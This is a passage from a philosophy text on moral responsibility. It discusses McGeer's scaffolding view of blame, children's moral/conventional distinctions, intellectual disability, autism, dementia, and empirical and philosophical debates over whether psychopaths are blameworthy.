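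The result depends on which capacity the practice is meant to cultivate. Puppies learn to bite more gently partly because their playmates yelp and stop playing. If a puppy learns to hold back because the yelp means pain, its playmates have made it more responsive to a reason, even if it does not recognise the pain *as* a reason. Someone who cared mainly about reducing cruelty might think this responsiveness was worth cultivating too. Vargas can exclude the puppy because the agency he wants to cultivate includes recognising moral considerations. But he needs an independent argument for valuing that kind of agency over the puppy's, since the good effects of blame and training alone cannot settle the choice.

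### McGeer and Pettit on creating the capacity

Vargas's responsible agent already has the ability that blame is supposed to improve. In "The Hard Problem of Responsibility" (2015), Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that holding someone responsible can also help create the capacity that makes her responsible, because people respond to reasons partly through their sensitivity to what others expect of them.

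McGeer (2018) starts *Scaffolding Agency* with a problem for views like Wallace's, on which a wrongdoer has a general capacity to respond to moral reasons but fails to use it. Suppose a woman mocks a colleague's stammer. If she failed to use her capacity because of some chance event, she seems unlucky rather than blameworthy. If she was too lazy to think about his feelings, we can ask whether she could have overcome her laziness. If she could not, it seems unfair to blame her. If she could, we have to explain why she didn't, and that explanation raises the same problem.

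McGeer answers that responding to moral reasons is a skill, like speaking a language. She follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in holding that someone exercising a skill keeps learning from earlier attempts, whereas someone acting from habit does the same thing each time. A skill comes in degrees and weakens without practice, and a social skill also depends on how other people react. If the colleague tells the woman that her joke was cruel, she may apologise. Or she may reply that he makes fun of her accent, and they will have to work out what they owe each other. Either way, at least one of them will probably notice more next time. On this view, telling her "You could have done otherwise" mainly urges her to do better, on the assumption that she is able to. McGeer calls such blame proleptic, meaning that it helps to bring about the ability it presupposes. Parents do something similar when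 they scold a toddler as if he already understood.

According to McGeer, a responsible agent needs only to be susceptible to the influence of the reactive attitudes, "experienced as a form of moral address". The woman need not have been able to see what was wrong with her joke when she made it, as long as blame can bring her to see it. This requirement is more demanding than merely being someone others choose to blame. McGeer compares that weaker standard to fashion, where the right people can make a pair of shoes fashionable just by approving of them. By the weaker standard, the animals that some societies have put on trial would have been responsible.

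A dog meets much of McGeer's description. A sheepdog's herding is a skill in Ryle's sense, and the dog develops it through constant feedback from the shepherd. The dog that stole the chops may also learn from its owner's anger. But McGeer also requires agents to experience the anger as moral address, which excludes both dogs. She explains that this means being aware that other people, through their reactions, make demands and comment on whether one's behaviour is acceptable. A dog can learn what makes its owner angry without any idea that the anger might be justified.

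McGeer has therefore reintroduced the capacity to recognise a reason, which Watson's argument required. Her version is more lenient because an agent can acquire this capacity by being blamed. Her wrongdoers also tend to explain themselves and argue back, which are ways of exchanging justifications, but her definition does not seem to require this, so it could include the adult who cannot speak or write but follows every complaint. Without the condition about moral address, her account would be much closer to Smart's, and the dog would be responsible again. The good effects of blame still help to explain why people should hold one another responsible, but because of this condition they no longer determine by themselves who is responsible.

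McGeer's leniency about timing also raises a problem. If the woman could not have seen that her joke was cruel, her colleague's reproach may do her good, but it is not obvious that she deserves it. Brink and Nelkin would say she had no fair opportunity to avoid the wrong. McGeer replies that we should ask what she deserves as someone still developing a skill, not how this one act came about. She thinks it would be disrespectful to deny the woman the feedback she needs. That is a good reason for the colleague to say something, but a weaker reason for him to resent her, since a calm explanation might teach her more. McGeer's reply also fits badly with Talbert's prisoners, whose condemnation of their murderers seems appropriate even if it teaches the murderers nothing.

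*A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* raises the worry that people susceptible to blame will do the right thing for the wrong reasons. The woman might stop making jokes about the stammer only because she hates being told off. She would resemble Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. The paper grants that McGeer has a sophisticated answer, but argues that she redefines sensitivity to moral reasons to fit the practice of blaming people.

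McGeer can fairly say that a reproach often draws attention to something beyond itself. If the woman learns that her colleague went home in tears, she may begin to care about how he feels, not just what he will say to her. One test is whether she still makes the joke when he is away and everyone else would laugh. The same test works for the dog. If it leaves the chops alone only while its owner is in the kitchen, it has learned when he will be angry but not why it should leave his lunch alone.

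## Young children and adults with cognitive disabilities

A four-year-old who leaves another child's lunch alone may, like the dog, have learned only that taking it makes adults angry. To check whether the child understands more than this, psychologists ask whether taking the lunch would still be wrong if the teacher said it was all right.

### The moral/conventional task

Elliot Turiel and other developmental psychologists built this question into the moral/conventional task, which compares two kinds of misbehaviour. A moral transgression, such as hitting or pulling hair, hurts someone. A conventional one, such as talking in class, only breaks a local rule. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, lists the criteria that the task uses to tell them apart:

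- whether the act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it
- how serious the act is
- whether the child explains what is wrong with it by pointing to the victim or to a rule

In a 1981 study, Judith Smetana showed preschool children, aged about two and a half to five, pictures of moral and conventional transgressions. She asked how bad each one was, how much punishment it deserved, and whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it. The children thought the moral transgressions were worse and were more likely to judge them wrong even without a rule. Levy cites further studies in which children as young as three accepted talking in class if the teacher permitted it, but rejected hitting even with permission.

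A child who answers this way seems to recognise a reason. If she cared only about adult anger, she should accept hitting once the teacher permits it, because nobody will be angry. She thinks something else counts against hitting, and she identifies it if she says "because it hurts".

A young child may know that an act is wrong and still not be moved by that knowledge. In a 1988 study, Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children stories about a child who steals sweets. Four-year-olds generally knew that stealing was wrong but expected the thief to feel pleased, whereas most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad. The children were predicting a thief's feelings rather than facing temptation themselves, but the result is a reason not to read too much into a young child's statement that something is wrong.

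The task also reveals little about whether a child can assess her own motives, since she is judging someone in a picture and has no anger of her own to question. She does give a reason, which shows the beginnings of exchanging justifications, but it is a reason for condemning somebody else, and nobody argues with her.

Levy reports several objections to treating the task as a test of morality in general. Its criteria can give conflicting results. Pinching someone hurts, for example, but is probably less serious than parking across a motorway slip road at rush hour. Permission can also matter morally, as when boxers agree to be punched. These objections matter less here, because the task only has to show that a child sees another's pain as a reason. The research by Rhodes and Chalik is a bigger complication, since it suggests that children may see this reason less clearly when the victim belongs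 to another group.

### What is a reprimand to a child?

If a three-year-old recognises some moral reasons, she already has part of what Watson thinks blame requires. Strawson describes young children as "potentially and increasingly capable" of holding moral attitudes and being their objects, but not yet truly capable of either. He therefore thinks that parents can only compromise between the participant and objective stances, and that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult.

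Strawson uses the many borderline cases of children's responsibility to argue against the idea that exemptions depend on determinism. An act is either determined or it isn't, so he thinks it would be grotesque to see growing up as a patchy escape from determinism. The borderline cases are also a good reason to think that whatever makes children responsible develops gradually.

Because children develop gradually, it is unclear what a father is doing when he reprimands his young daughter. If she is not yet accountable, he might only be training her, in which case it should not matter whether his words are true as long as they work. Or he might be blaming her as if she already understood, in the hope that this will help her understand, as McGeer suggests.

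Suppose a four-year-old pushes her brother off a swing. Her father says, "You hurt him, and you'd promised him the next go." She can see that her brother is crying and that this is a reason not to have pushed him. But she may not understand how a promise can still bind her when she wants to go on swinging. Her father's remark about the hurt is then a real, if gentle, reproach, while his remark about the promise is closer to a lesson. A parent can reproach a child for ignoring the reasons she grasps while teaching her the ones she doesn't, so Strawson's compromise need not be a single attitude halfway between resentment and training.

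Even the reproach should be gentler than it would be for an adult, because a four-year-old who sees that pushing hurts may find it very hard to stop when she is angry. She can see fewer reasons than an adult can, and she can't act on them as reliably.

### Mild intellectual disability

Children's capacities mostly grow together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters for responsibility. In some adults, one capacity is much weaker than another. Shoemaker discusses, for example, adults with mild intellectual disabilities, who may judge poorly but feel what they have done to someone. He concludes that many of them are accountable but not answerable. In a passage Talbert quotes, he says that asking such a person to feel what she has done can be fitting "precisely because it is a concrete appeal unreliant on judgment".

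Imagine that Carol, who has a mild intellectual disability, works in a café and tells the customers that her colleague is pregnant. The colleague wanted to keep this private and is upset. Carol cannot follow the explanation that good news may be one person's to tell, but she can see that her colleague is upset and feels miserable about it. On Shoemaker's view, criticising Carol's judgment would be out of place, but she can take in and respond to "Look how you've upset me."

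Carol's distress shows that she is the kind of person who can be accountable, but not that she is to blame for telling the customers. If she had no idea that telling them would upset her colleague, she showed no disregard for her. But if she remembers how upset her colleague was and repeats the news the next day because she enjoys the customers' reactions, her colleague has good reason to be angry.

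This is a problem for R. Jay Wallace if he requires accountable agents to be able to argue about justifications. It is less clear that Carol could be accountable without recognising any reasons. Talbert explains that, for Shoemaker, the target of anger must be able to understand and meet the demand it communicates. To understand the demand, Carol has to connect her colleague's distress with what she did and see that her colleague is complaining, not just crying. That seems to involve a simple grasp of a reason against what she did, even if she could never defend that reason in a discussion.

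Carol is also only one imaginary person. Members of Self Advocates Becoming Empowered, an American organisation led by people with intellectual disabilities, publicly demand accountability from the rest of society, so they do exchange justifications with others. Ciurria (2025), in *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies*, criticises theories of responsibility for treating disability as a problem or a test case. The criticism is fair when philosophers judge a person's responsibility from a diagnosis alone. Murphy and Washington (2022), in *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, avoid this by looking at particular abilities in particular circumstances. They say that someone with a moderate cognitive disability might understand why she should turn up to work on time but not appreciate the reasons for other actions. She may also be able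 to act as an agent only if the people and places around her suit her needs.

### Autism and moral concern

Autism raises the opposite problem to Carol's, because many autistic people reason carefully about morality but find it difficult to read other people. A common explanation of why psychopaths seem indifferent to morality is that they lack empathy. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, rejects this explanation. Her argument is roughly this:

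1. Autistic people and psychopaths both lack empathy.
2. Many autistic people nevertheless have deep moral concerns and a sense of duty.
3. So a lack of empathy cannot explain why psychopaths are amoral.

Kennett thinks autistic people have a "reverence for reason" that psychopaths lack, meaning a concern to find out what they ought to do and to do it. She takes this to support Kant, who based morality on reason, over Hume, who based it on feeling.

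McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, agrees that autistic people can be moral agents but thinks feeling is still essential to moral agency. She distinguishes between compassion for others, concern with one's place in society, and concern with order and meaning in the world as a whole. In her view, a passion for order motivates much of autistic people's moral life. For example, an autistic woman might return extra change to a shop because she cannot bear to leave the mistake uncorrected, even if she has not imagined how the shopkeeper would feel.

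An untidy bookshelf might bother her in the same way, which is a problem for this explanation. Her concern does not look moral unless she sees the difference between an untidy shelf and money that belongs to someone else. If she does see it, she recognises a moral reason, as Kennett says, whatever makes that reason matter to her. Kennett and McGeer can therefore disagree about what motivates her while agreeing that she does not need to empathise readily to be a moral agent.

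Kennett's first premise is doubtful in any case. Someone who doesn't notice that a friend is upset may be very upset herself once she finds out, so difficulty reading people is not a complete lack of empathy. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), a post by an autistic writer, also points out that non-autistic people often fail to empathise with autistic people. If poor empathy reduces moral agency, non-autistic people's agency must be reduced too, at least in how they treat autistic people.

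Shoemaker suggested in 2015 that some autistic people are answerable but not accountable, because of their difficulty with empathy, but in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed* (Shoemaker 2022) he says that exempting them is "off the table". He draws on autistic people's accounts of their own lives, including an open letter to parents in which Jim Sinclair wrote, "It takes more work to communicate with someone whose native language isn't yours." According to Shoemaker, many autistic people clearly have a moral identity, meaning that they care about what sort of person to be, and they act on it. They value things like calm, familiarity and respect for personal space, as many other people do.

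The new verdict is more convincing than the old one, but it is in tension with Shoemaker's earlier theory. On that theory, cares and commitments are enough only for attributability, and accountability requires empathy. If a moral identity is enough for accountability, it is harder to see how accountability differs from attributability. He could keep the theory by saying that many autistic people have all the empathy it requires, because they can take another person's interests seriously once they know about them.

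Autistic people's moral thinking also bears on theories that base praise on good will. Arpaly gives people credit for responding to what makes an act right, such as the fact that it spares someone pain. An autistic man who cannot tell which remarks will hurt might follow a rule never to comment on anyone's appearance, because he has learned that doing so is wrong. Field (2021) argues in *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* that we should ask whether people respond to the reasons we can reasonably expect them to, whatever those reasons are. On this view, the man deserves credit for following his rule, since he is doing what he can with the information he has.

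Jefferson and Sifferd (2023), in *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience*, suggest that autistic people depend less than others on social approval for their moral judgments, although they generally care about being able to justify what they do. Following rules rigidly can even protect them when the people around them start making convenient exceptions. McGeer's view that people learn to respond to moral reasons through others' reactions has to allow for this, because those reactions can also teach people to ignore a reason.

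### Caring with dementia

People in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease may be unable to make sensible decisions about their own futures but still be kind. For Shoemaker, this kindness can reflect well on them even when they are no longer answerable for their choices. When the sister takes her nurse's hand, for example, her kindness belongs to her in a way that a reflex does not, because she cares about the nurse.

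Packard's *Marginal Agents* discusses Shoemaker's work alongside that of the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska. According to Jaworska, a person who cares about someone in this way is glad when things go well for them, afraid when they are in danger and sad when they are hurt. These emotions form a coherent pattern over time, but the person doesn't need to reflect on them. Jaworska also argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, in the sense of thinking that they matter, even if they need help to act on their values.

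Jaworska's account of caring seems to apply to many young children too, although Shoemaker's theory may exclude the youngest even from attributability. A three-year-old who worries about her baby brother whenever he cries, and is delighted when he laughs, has the pattern of emotions that Jaworska describes. If that pattern makes the old woman's kindness her own, it is hard to deny that the girl's kindness is her own too.

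Accountability is harder to judge in dementia because it depends partly on memory. If an old woman with dementia snaps at her nurse and has forgotten it ten minutes later, a complaint may only bewilder her. But she might still have been able to see, when she snapped, that she was being unkind. The nurse may have been right to feel hurt, even though there is no longer any use in telling her so.

### How responsibility can come in degrees

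These cases suggest that people can be partly responsible, but "partly" needs explaining. In *Executive Function, Disability, and Agency* (2018), Timpe argues that some disabilities reduce agency without removing it, by affecting the mental processes used to plan and control actions. He adds in *Agency and Disability* (2018) that different disabilities affect different capacities. David DeGrazia also treats moral agency as a matter of degree in his work on animals.

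One way to measure the degree is by the range of situations in which someone would respond to a moral reason. Suppose Leon, who has a mild intellectual disability, shares a flat with Ruth. Imagine ten occasions on which he has good reason to leave something of hers alone:

| Situation | Occasions | Leon sees the reason | Leon acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth is there and objects | 4 | 4 | 4 |
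| Ruth is out, but he has seen her upset about this before | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The reason is her privacy, and she would never find out | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Leon sees the reason on seven occasions out of ten and acts on it on six. These figures describe his abilities fairly well, but we cannot tell from them how responsible he is for a particular act. If he reads Ruth's diary, he is not responsible for invading her privacy, because he cannot see what is wrong with it. If he grabs her chocolate while she is telling him not to, he may be as responsible as anybody.

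D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory with a different measure. They ask how much the situation would have to change before the agent recognised a sufficient reason to do something else and acted on it. The smaller the change, the more responsible the agent is. Suppose Leon eats Ruth's chocolate while she is out, although he remembers how upset she was last time. If a note on the cupboard would have stopped him, he was close to doing the right thing, and she can reasonably be quite cross. If he would have stopped only if she had walked in and shouted, he was less responsive to the reason not to eat it and is less to blame.

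This measure has to compare reasons of the same kind. Leon might also have left the chocolate alone if it had smelled bad, but that small change doesn't show how well he responds to Ruth's feelings. With that restriction, the range shows which reasons he can see, and the size of the change shows how easily he can act on one of them. Someone who cannot see a given kind of reason at all is not to blame for ignoring it. Above that threshold, responsibility comes in degrees.

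A person may see and even feel a reason without having much control over whether they act on it. Baehni (2025), in *Borderline personality disorder and moral responsibility*, reports evidence that people with this disorder, which involves unstable emotions and intense anger, have more capacity for empathy than most people. But they may struggle to control their anger, and they often wrongly believe that others mean them harm. Baehni concludes that they are usually less responsible for their outbursts than other people would be.

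The law often has to draw a sharp line for responsibility, even though the abilities it depends on develop gradually. In England and Wales, children become criminally responsible at ten, the age of the two boys who killed the toddler James Bulger in 1993. A fixed age spares courts from measuring every child's abilities.

### Unfair blame and unwanted exemption

Overestimating or underestimating a person's partial capacities can harm that person. Teachers used to scold children with dyslexia for being lazy when more effort would not have helped. In a more extreme example from Shoemaker, a woman with schizophrenia tries to kill a man to protect everyone, because she believes he is the devil. People who held her fully accountable based on her own understanding of the situation would have to thank her, which is absurd, but it would be unfair to blame her for not knowing better.

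But exempting people from responsibility can hurt them, because others may also withdraw from them emotionally. As evidence, Shoemaker cites research on husbands and wives whose affection fades when a spouse develops Alzheimer's. Murphy and Washington think that wrongly denying someone's moral agency is ethically much worse than wrongly ascribing it. That seems right for a friendship, where an undeserved complaint is easy to take back, but much less plausible in a criminal court, where wrongly ascribing agency can put someone in prison for years.

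Shoemaker's solution is to separate accountability from personal relationships, which Strawson had tied together. People can share jokes, grief and affection with someone they would never hold accountable. He mentions the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who has written about her emotional life with her daughter Sesha, who has a profound intellectual disability. If he is right, a man can stop blaming his wife for what she does because of her dementia without withdrawing from her.

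This removes much, but not all, of the harm of exemption. Carol's friends might be very fond of her and still tell her, whenever she hurts one of them, that it doesn't matter. She may know that she has hurt someone and want to put it right, but her friends treat her as if she had nothing to apologise for.

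## Psychopaths

Carol can feel that she has hurt someone, but she cannot follow an argument about why it was wrong. Many philosophers and psychologists think psychopaths have the opposite problem. On this view, a psychopath can explain why an act is wrong as fluently as anyone, but does not grasp why another person's pain should count against causing it. The psychopath who bites a woman's hand because it amuses him knows that the bite hurts and that people will call it wrong. He may lack something else that responsibility requires, but he has intelligence and a command of moral language.

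Experiments have tested whether real psychopaths lack anything of the kind, and the results are much less clear than philosophers usually assume.

### Diagnosis by checklist

The modern idea of psychopathy comes largely from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* appeared in 1941. Cleckley compared one patient's inability to see good, evil and love to colour blindness. He thought the man could repeat the right words but had no way of realising that he did not understand them. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the idea back to the eighteenth-century physician Benjamin Rush, who described people who could not tell right from wrong but were otherwise sane.

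Clinicians now usually diagnose psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and gives them 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items. The maximum score is 40, and *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* gives the usual threshold for diagnosis as 30. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* divides the items into two broad factors. The first covers emotions and dealings with others, including lack of empathy, shallow feelings and habitual lying, and the second covers impulsive, irresponsible and criminal behaviour.

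A person can meet the threshold without fitting Cleckley's description. Someone who scored 0 for both lack of remorse and lack of empathy could still score 36 points on the other 18 items. Such a score would be unusual, but because it is possible, the diagnosis alone does not establish that a person is blind to moral reasons. Philosophers tend to use "psychopath" for someone who is blind to them, so their arguments about psychopaths may not apply to everyone with the diagnosis.

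### Do psychopaths distinguish moral from conventional rules?

The most influential evidence of moral blindness comes from a 1995 study by the psychologist James Blair. He gave psychopaths the moral/conventional task, which asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. He expected them to say that hitting someone, like talking in class, would be acceptable if it were allowed. But they tended to make the opposite mistake, and said that breaking either a moral or a conventional rule would be wrong even with permission.

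Blair suggested that the men, who were all in custody, wanted to seem reformed. This is plausible, but if they were pretending, their answers are poor evidence of what they thought. The answers might still show that the men didn't understand the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Insisting that talking in class is wrong even when the teacher allows it sounds odd rather than reformed, and someone who understood the distinction could have pretended more convincingly. Other researchers have suggested that these men simply regard all rules as moral.

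Sackris also points out that Blair tested only ten psychopaths, all white men, and that only six failed to draw the distinction as the comparison group did. Their average score on a shortened version of the checklist was 31.6, and Blair did not say how many scored below 30.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a list of misdeeds and told them that half would be wrong even without a rule against them. This removed the incentive to seem strict, because prisoners could not do well by calling everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the misdeeds, but intelligence and some groups of psychopathic traits did.

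Levy objects that this changed the task. Once the prisoners knew that there was a correct number of answers, they could try to work out what most people would say, as an anthropologist can for a society whose morality she rejects. He notes that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the prisoners' scores, and that prisoners with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. Both findings make sense if some prisoners relied on intelligence and others on their own moral views.

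Levy's objection is a good reason not to conclude from this experiment that psychopaths understand what is wrong with hitting, but it provides little evidence that they don't. Sackris's claim that every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed is slightly too strong. According to Levy, a 2010 study of young offenders found that those with high psychopathy scores could tell the two kinds of misdeed apart, but could not reliably use the question about authority to distinguish them.

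One way to meet Levy's objection is to ask people separately what they think and what they believe society thinks. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports an online study that did this with moral dilemmas. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their personal standards and in their understanding of what society accepts. However, the participants were ordinary members of the public, and few would have come near the threshold for a diagnosis.

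### Dilemmas and distress

Other researchers have used dilemmas about killing. In one, a runaway train will kill five people unless you push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another, you can save the five by flipping a switch that sends the train towards one person. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, put 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups were less willing to kill with their own hands than from a distance, and their answers did not differ significantly.

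Unlike the other groups, the 14 psychopaths also showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a stressful test. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can make normal moral judgments without normal emotions, and that psychopaths lack concern for what they know to be right.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion on its own. In eight of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person for the sake of others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to do it, but with 14 people this could easily be chance. The researchers also used a threshold of 26 on the checklist instead of 30. And they asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether it would be right.

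Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of .16 with unusual answers to dilemmas like these, and of .10 with less developed reasoning on tests that ask, for example, which considerations matter when a man could steal a drug to save his wife's life. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and 1 per cent of the variation in results on the reasoning tests.

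These small effects make it hard to believe that psychopaths are generally incapable of moral thought. But the tests may miss the ability that matters. A utilitarian philosopher would also give the "unusual" answer that they would push the man off the bridge. Someone who gives that answer may care deeply about all six people, or may care about none of them and still see that one death is fewer than five.

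Reactions to distress might be more revealing. In 1997 Blair and his colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopaths convicted of murder or manslaughter and measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a sign of emotional arousal. The men reacted less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to a snake or a shark's open mouth. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports that people in the community with more psychopathic traits differed from others in their moral judgments about frightening people, but hardly at all in their judgments about injuring them. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* reports that prisoners who scored higher on the checklist's emotional and interpersonal items described themselves as less concerned about others.

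If these findings hold up, many psychopaths respond less than other people to one important kind of reason, which is very different from being unable to respond to it. Total scores may also hide differences between psychopaths, since *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different groups of traits on the checklist affect moral decisions in opposite directions.

### Larsen against Sinnott-Armstrong

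Some researchers now doubt that psychopaths have any moral deficit. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) reviews research from 1980 to 2024 and calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", one that keeps attracting researchers long after the evidence refuted it. He says that nobody has documented a clear case of a person who fits the whole description. In a 2020 review, he and two colleagues concluded that people with the diagnosis seemed as capable of moral judgment as anyone else. Larsen grants that some of them seem to lack empathy, but he denies that this is good evidence that they are unable to feel it.

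In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks the older tests measured the wrong thing. He grants that psychopaths can say that murder is wrong, but suspects that they say so only for its effect on other people. He therefore looks for implicit moral attitudes, which are immediate reactions that a person does not choose and cannot easily fake.

*Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, 2016) describes such a test. Two words flash one after the other, such as "murder" and then "baking". The participant has to ignore the first and say, in well under a second, whether the second names something wrong. Someone who reacts strongly to "murder" will sometimes call baking wrong by mistake, so the researchers count these mistakes to estimate the strength of the reaction. Among 235 people, mostly not criminals, those with more psychopathic traits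 tended to have weaker reactions, with a correlation of -.20.

According to Sinnott-Armstrong, when prisoners took tests of this sort, those low in psychopathy reacted to words for moral wrongs as expected. In those high in psychopathy, this reaction was much weaker or absent, although they reacted normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. He infers that psychopaths do not *appreciate* that murder is wrong. This matters legally because many jurisdictions excuse a defendant whose mental disorder prevented him from appreciating that his act was wrong, even if he knew it was illegal.

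In 2013, Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Borg published a review that found no good evidence of severe moral deficits in psychopaths. Larsen cites it in support of his own view in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*. This is awkward for Sinnott-Armstrong, but he could fairly answer that he has since found better evidence. The more serious problem is that a quick reaction to a word may have little to do with appreciating a reason.

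Another of Cameron and colleagues' experiments suggests that the test may not measure whether someone appreciates moral reasons. They tested voters in North Carolina on the day of a referendum on banning gay marriage. Voters who supported the ban seemed to react to the words "gay marriage" much as they did to words such as "murder", though the result was weak. The test detects what someone has learned to regard as wrong, whether or not there is any reason against it. Huckleberry Finn would probably have reacted badly to the words "helping a runaway", but this would not show that he appreciated a reason against helping Jim. Conversely, a detective who reads the word "murder" fifty times a day might stop reacting to it without forgetting what is so terrible about murder.

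The prison result is some evidence that psychopaths' moral talk is hollow. But a missing reaction alone does not show that they cannot see a victim's suffering as a reason. A better test would be whether the suffering ever changes what they do when they have nothing to gain.

Sackris doubts that there could be a specifically moral deficit. He argues that the brain has no separate system for moral judgment, so nothing could damage a person's moral judgment and leave the rest of his judgment intact. But a deficit can affect one area of life even if no part of the brain is devoted to that area. A man who cannot hear high notes will miss most birdsong, though nobody has a separate faculty for hearing birdsong. Similarly, someone unmoved by other people's distress would go wrong mainly in moral matters, because other people's distress counts most there.

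### Levy's argument from content

Suppose that at least a few people really are as philosophers describe them. They know which acts hurt others and which acts people condemn, but cannot see the hurt as a reason. In "The Responsibility of the Psychopath Revisited" (2007), Levy argued that such people are not morally responsible because they lack the moral knowledge they would need to control their actions in the light of moral reasons. In his later paper he argues that they deserve much less blame than other wrongdoers even if responsibility does not require that knowledge. The argument is aimed at attributionists, who base blame on the attitude that an act expresses:

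1. How much we blame someone should depend on the moral content of his act.
2. This content depends on what he intends, and on which facts he is aware of and treats as possibly relevant.
3. A psychopath may know that his act causes distress, but the distress does not figure in his thinking as a moral reason, not even as one to ignore.
4. Therefore, his act has little moral content, and he deserves little blame for it.

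Levy supports the third step with his example of an anthropologist. She knows that the people she studies forbid certain acts, but she thinks their rules have no force apart from the fact that people accept them. If she breaks one, she does not defy morality. If a psychopath in a slave-owning society cannot be bothered to help hunt down a runaway, he breaks a rule that everyone around him considers moral, but we would not blame him. Levy thinks the situation looks the same to him when he breaks a genuine moral rule, because in both cases he knows only that other people object.

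But the psychopath can see a difference between staying at home instead of joining the hunt, which hurts nobody, and breaking someone's arm to get her purse, which he knows hurts her. Levy has to say that this knowledge adds very little to the content of the act if the psychopath does not regard the hurt as a moral reason. Attributionists dispute this.

The argument is even weaker for the psychopath who bites for fun. Levy mainly considers violence used as a means to something else, where the victim's pain is a side effect. The biter wants the woman to be in pain, so by Levy's definition her pain is part of the content of what he does.

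### Can a psychopath intend to harm a person?

Levy's second argument is about what psychopaths think they are harming. He holds that a person, unlike most animals, has plans and projects for the future, and that killing or badly hurting a person is especially wrong partly because it wrecks those plans and projects. Understanding this requires what psychologists call mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's future from the inside. Levy thinks many psychopaths do this badly. One prisoner told interviewers that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he was qualified for none of these jobs. Someone who cannot take his own future seriously may not understand what he takes from others when he kills them. Another prisoner said he felt no worse about his victims than about squashing a bug.

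On this argument, such a psychopath can intend at most the kind of harm one might do to an animal. Even if that is true, it excuses less than Levy suggests. A man who tortures a dog because he enjoys its howling is cruel, and most people would blame him severely. The argument might make a psychopath less blameworthy for ending someone's plans, but not for enjoying her pain.

The evidence is also weak. The prisoner may have been boasting or daydreaming, and plenty of people with no disorder are very bad at planning. Another of Levy's examples, a man who conned elderly women out of their money, seems to count against his argument, because it is difficult to deceive people about their future without some idea of what they hope for. Levy restricts the argument to psychopaths who plan badly, and says that the more capable ones may deserve more blame.

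### Walking on the grass

Shoemaker agrees with Levy that someone who cannot see others' interests as reasons cannot show them the ill will that anger responds to. Both defend this with a thought experiment about plants. Levy's is about a woman who unknowingly harms a rose by picking it. In his 2011 paper on the three kinds of responsibility, Shoemaker imagines aliens who live on Earth and share most of our morality, but also think it is wrong to walk on grass. They can imagine what it is like for a blade of grass to be bent or broken, and they find it terrible. We cannot imagine this, so although we could learn the rule and keep off the grass to please the aliens, the reason behind it would mean nothing to us. Shoemaker thinks that if we crossed a lawn anyway, we would not be showing the grass ill will, and that psychopaths are in the same position toward other people.

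Talbert answered in "Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths" (2012) that a psychopath who can weigh reasons, but treats another person's suffering as no reason at all, shows contempt for that person even though he could not have judged otherwise. Talbert thinks the victim can still object to being treated as though she did not matter.

The two sides seem to be imagining different walks across the lawn. Here are four, starting with the most innocent:

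1. You have never heard that grass can suffer.
2. The aliens tell you that it suffers, but you have no idea what they mean.
3. You fully believe that the grass suffers as you would if someone broke your fingers, and you cross the lawn to save a minute.
4. You believe this, and go out of your way to stamp on the grass because you like the thought of its pain.

Shoemaker is clearly right about the first two cases. You may be rude to the aliens in the second, but you have no attitude to the grass's suffering, because you don't understand that grass suffers. The fourth case is plainly malice. The third is harder, but Talbert has the stronger argument if you can weigh one thing against another. You compared a minute of your time with terrible pain and decided that the pain didn't matter, whereas a cow wandering across the same lawn would have made no such comparison.

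Shoemaker could reply that nobody can be in the third position. Perhaps you cannot fully believe that something is in agony without seeing some reason to spare it, and someone who claims to believe it but sees no such reason is only repeating a word, as Cleckley thought his patient did. That may be true of certain kinds of suffering. Levy quotes a rapist who said he did not really understand his victims' fear, because "I've been scared myself, and it wasn't unpleasant". If he was telling the truth, he knew that his victims were afraid but not how bad it was for them, which puts him in something like the second position with respect to fear.

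A psychopath who does not understand how unpleasant fear is probably still understands that pain is unpleasant. Psychopaths avoid being hurt, and a man who bites someone in order to hurt her must know that pain is unpleasant. This fits Cardinale and Marsh's finding that psychopathic traits affect judgments about causing fear much more than judgments about injuring people. He could therefore be to blame for injuring her but much less to blame for terrifying her.

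### Malice without accountability

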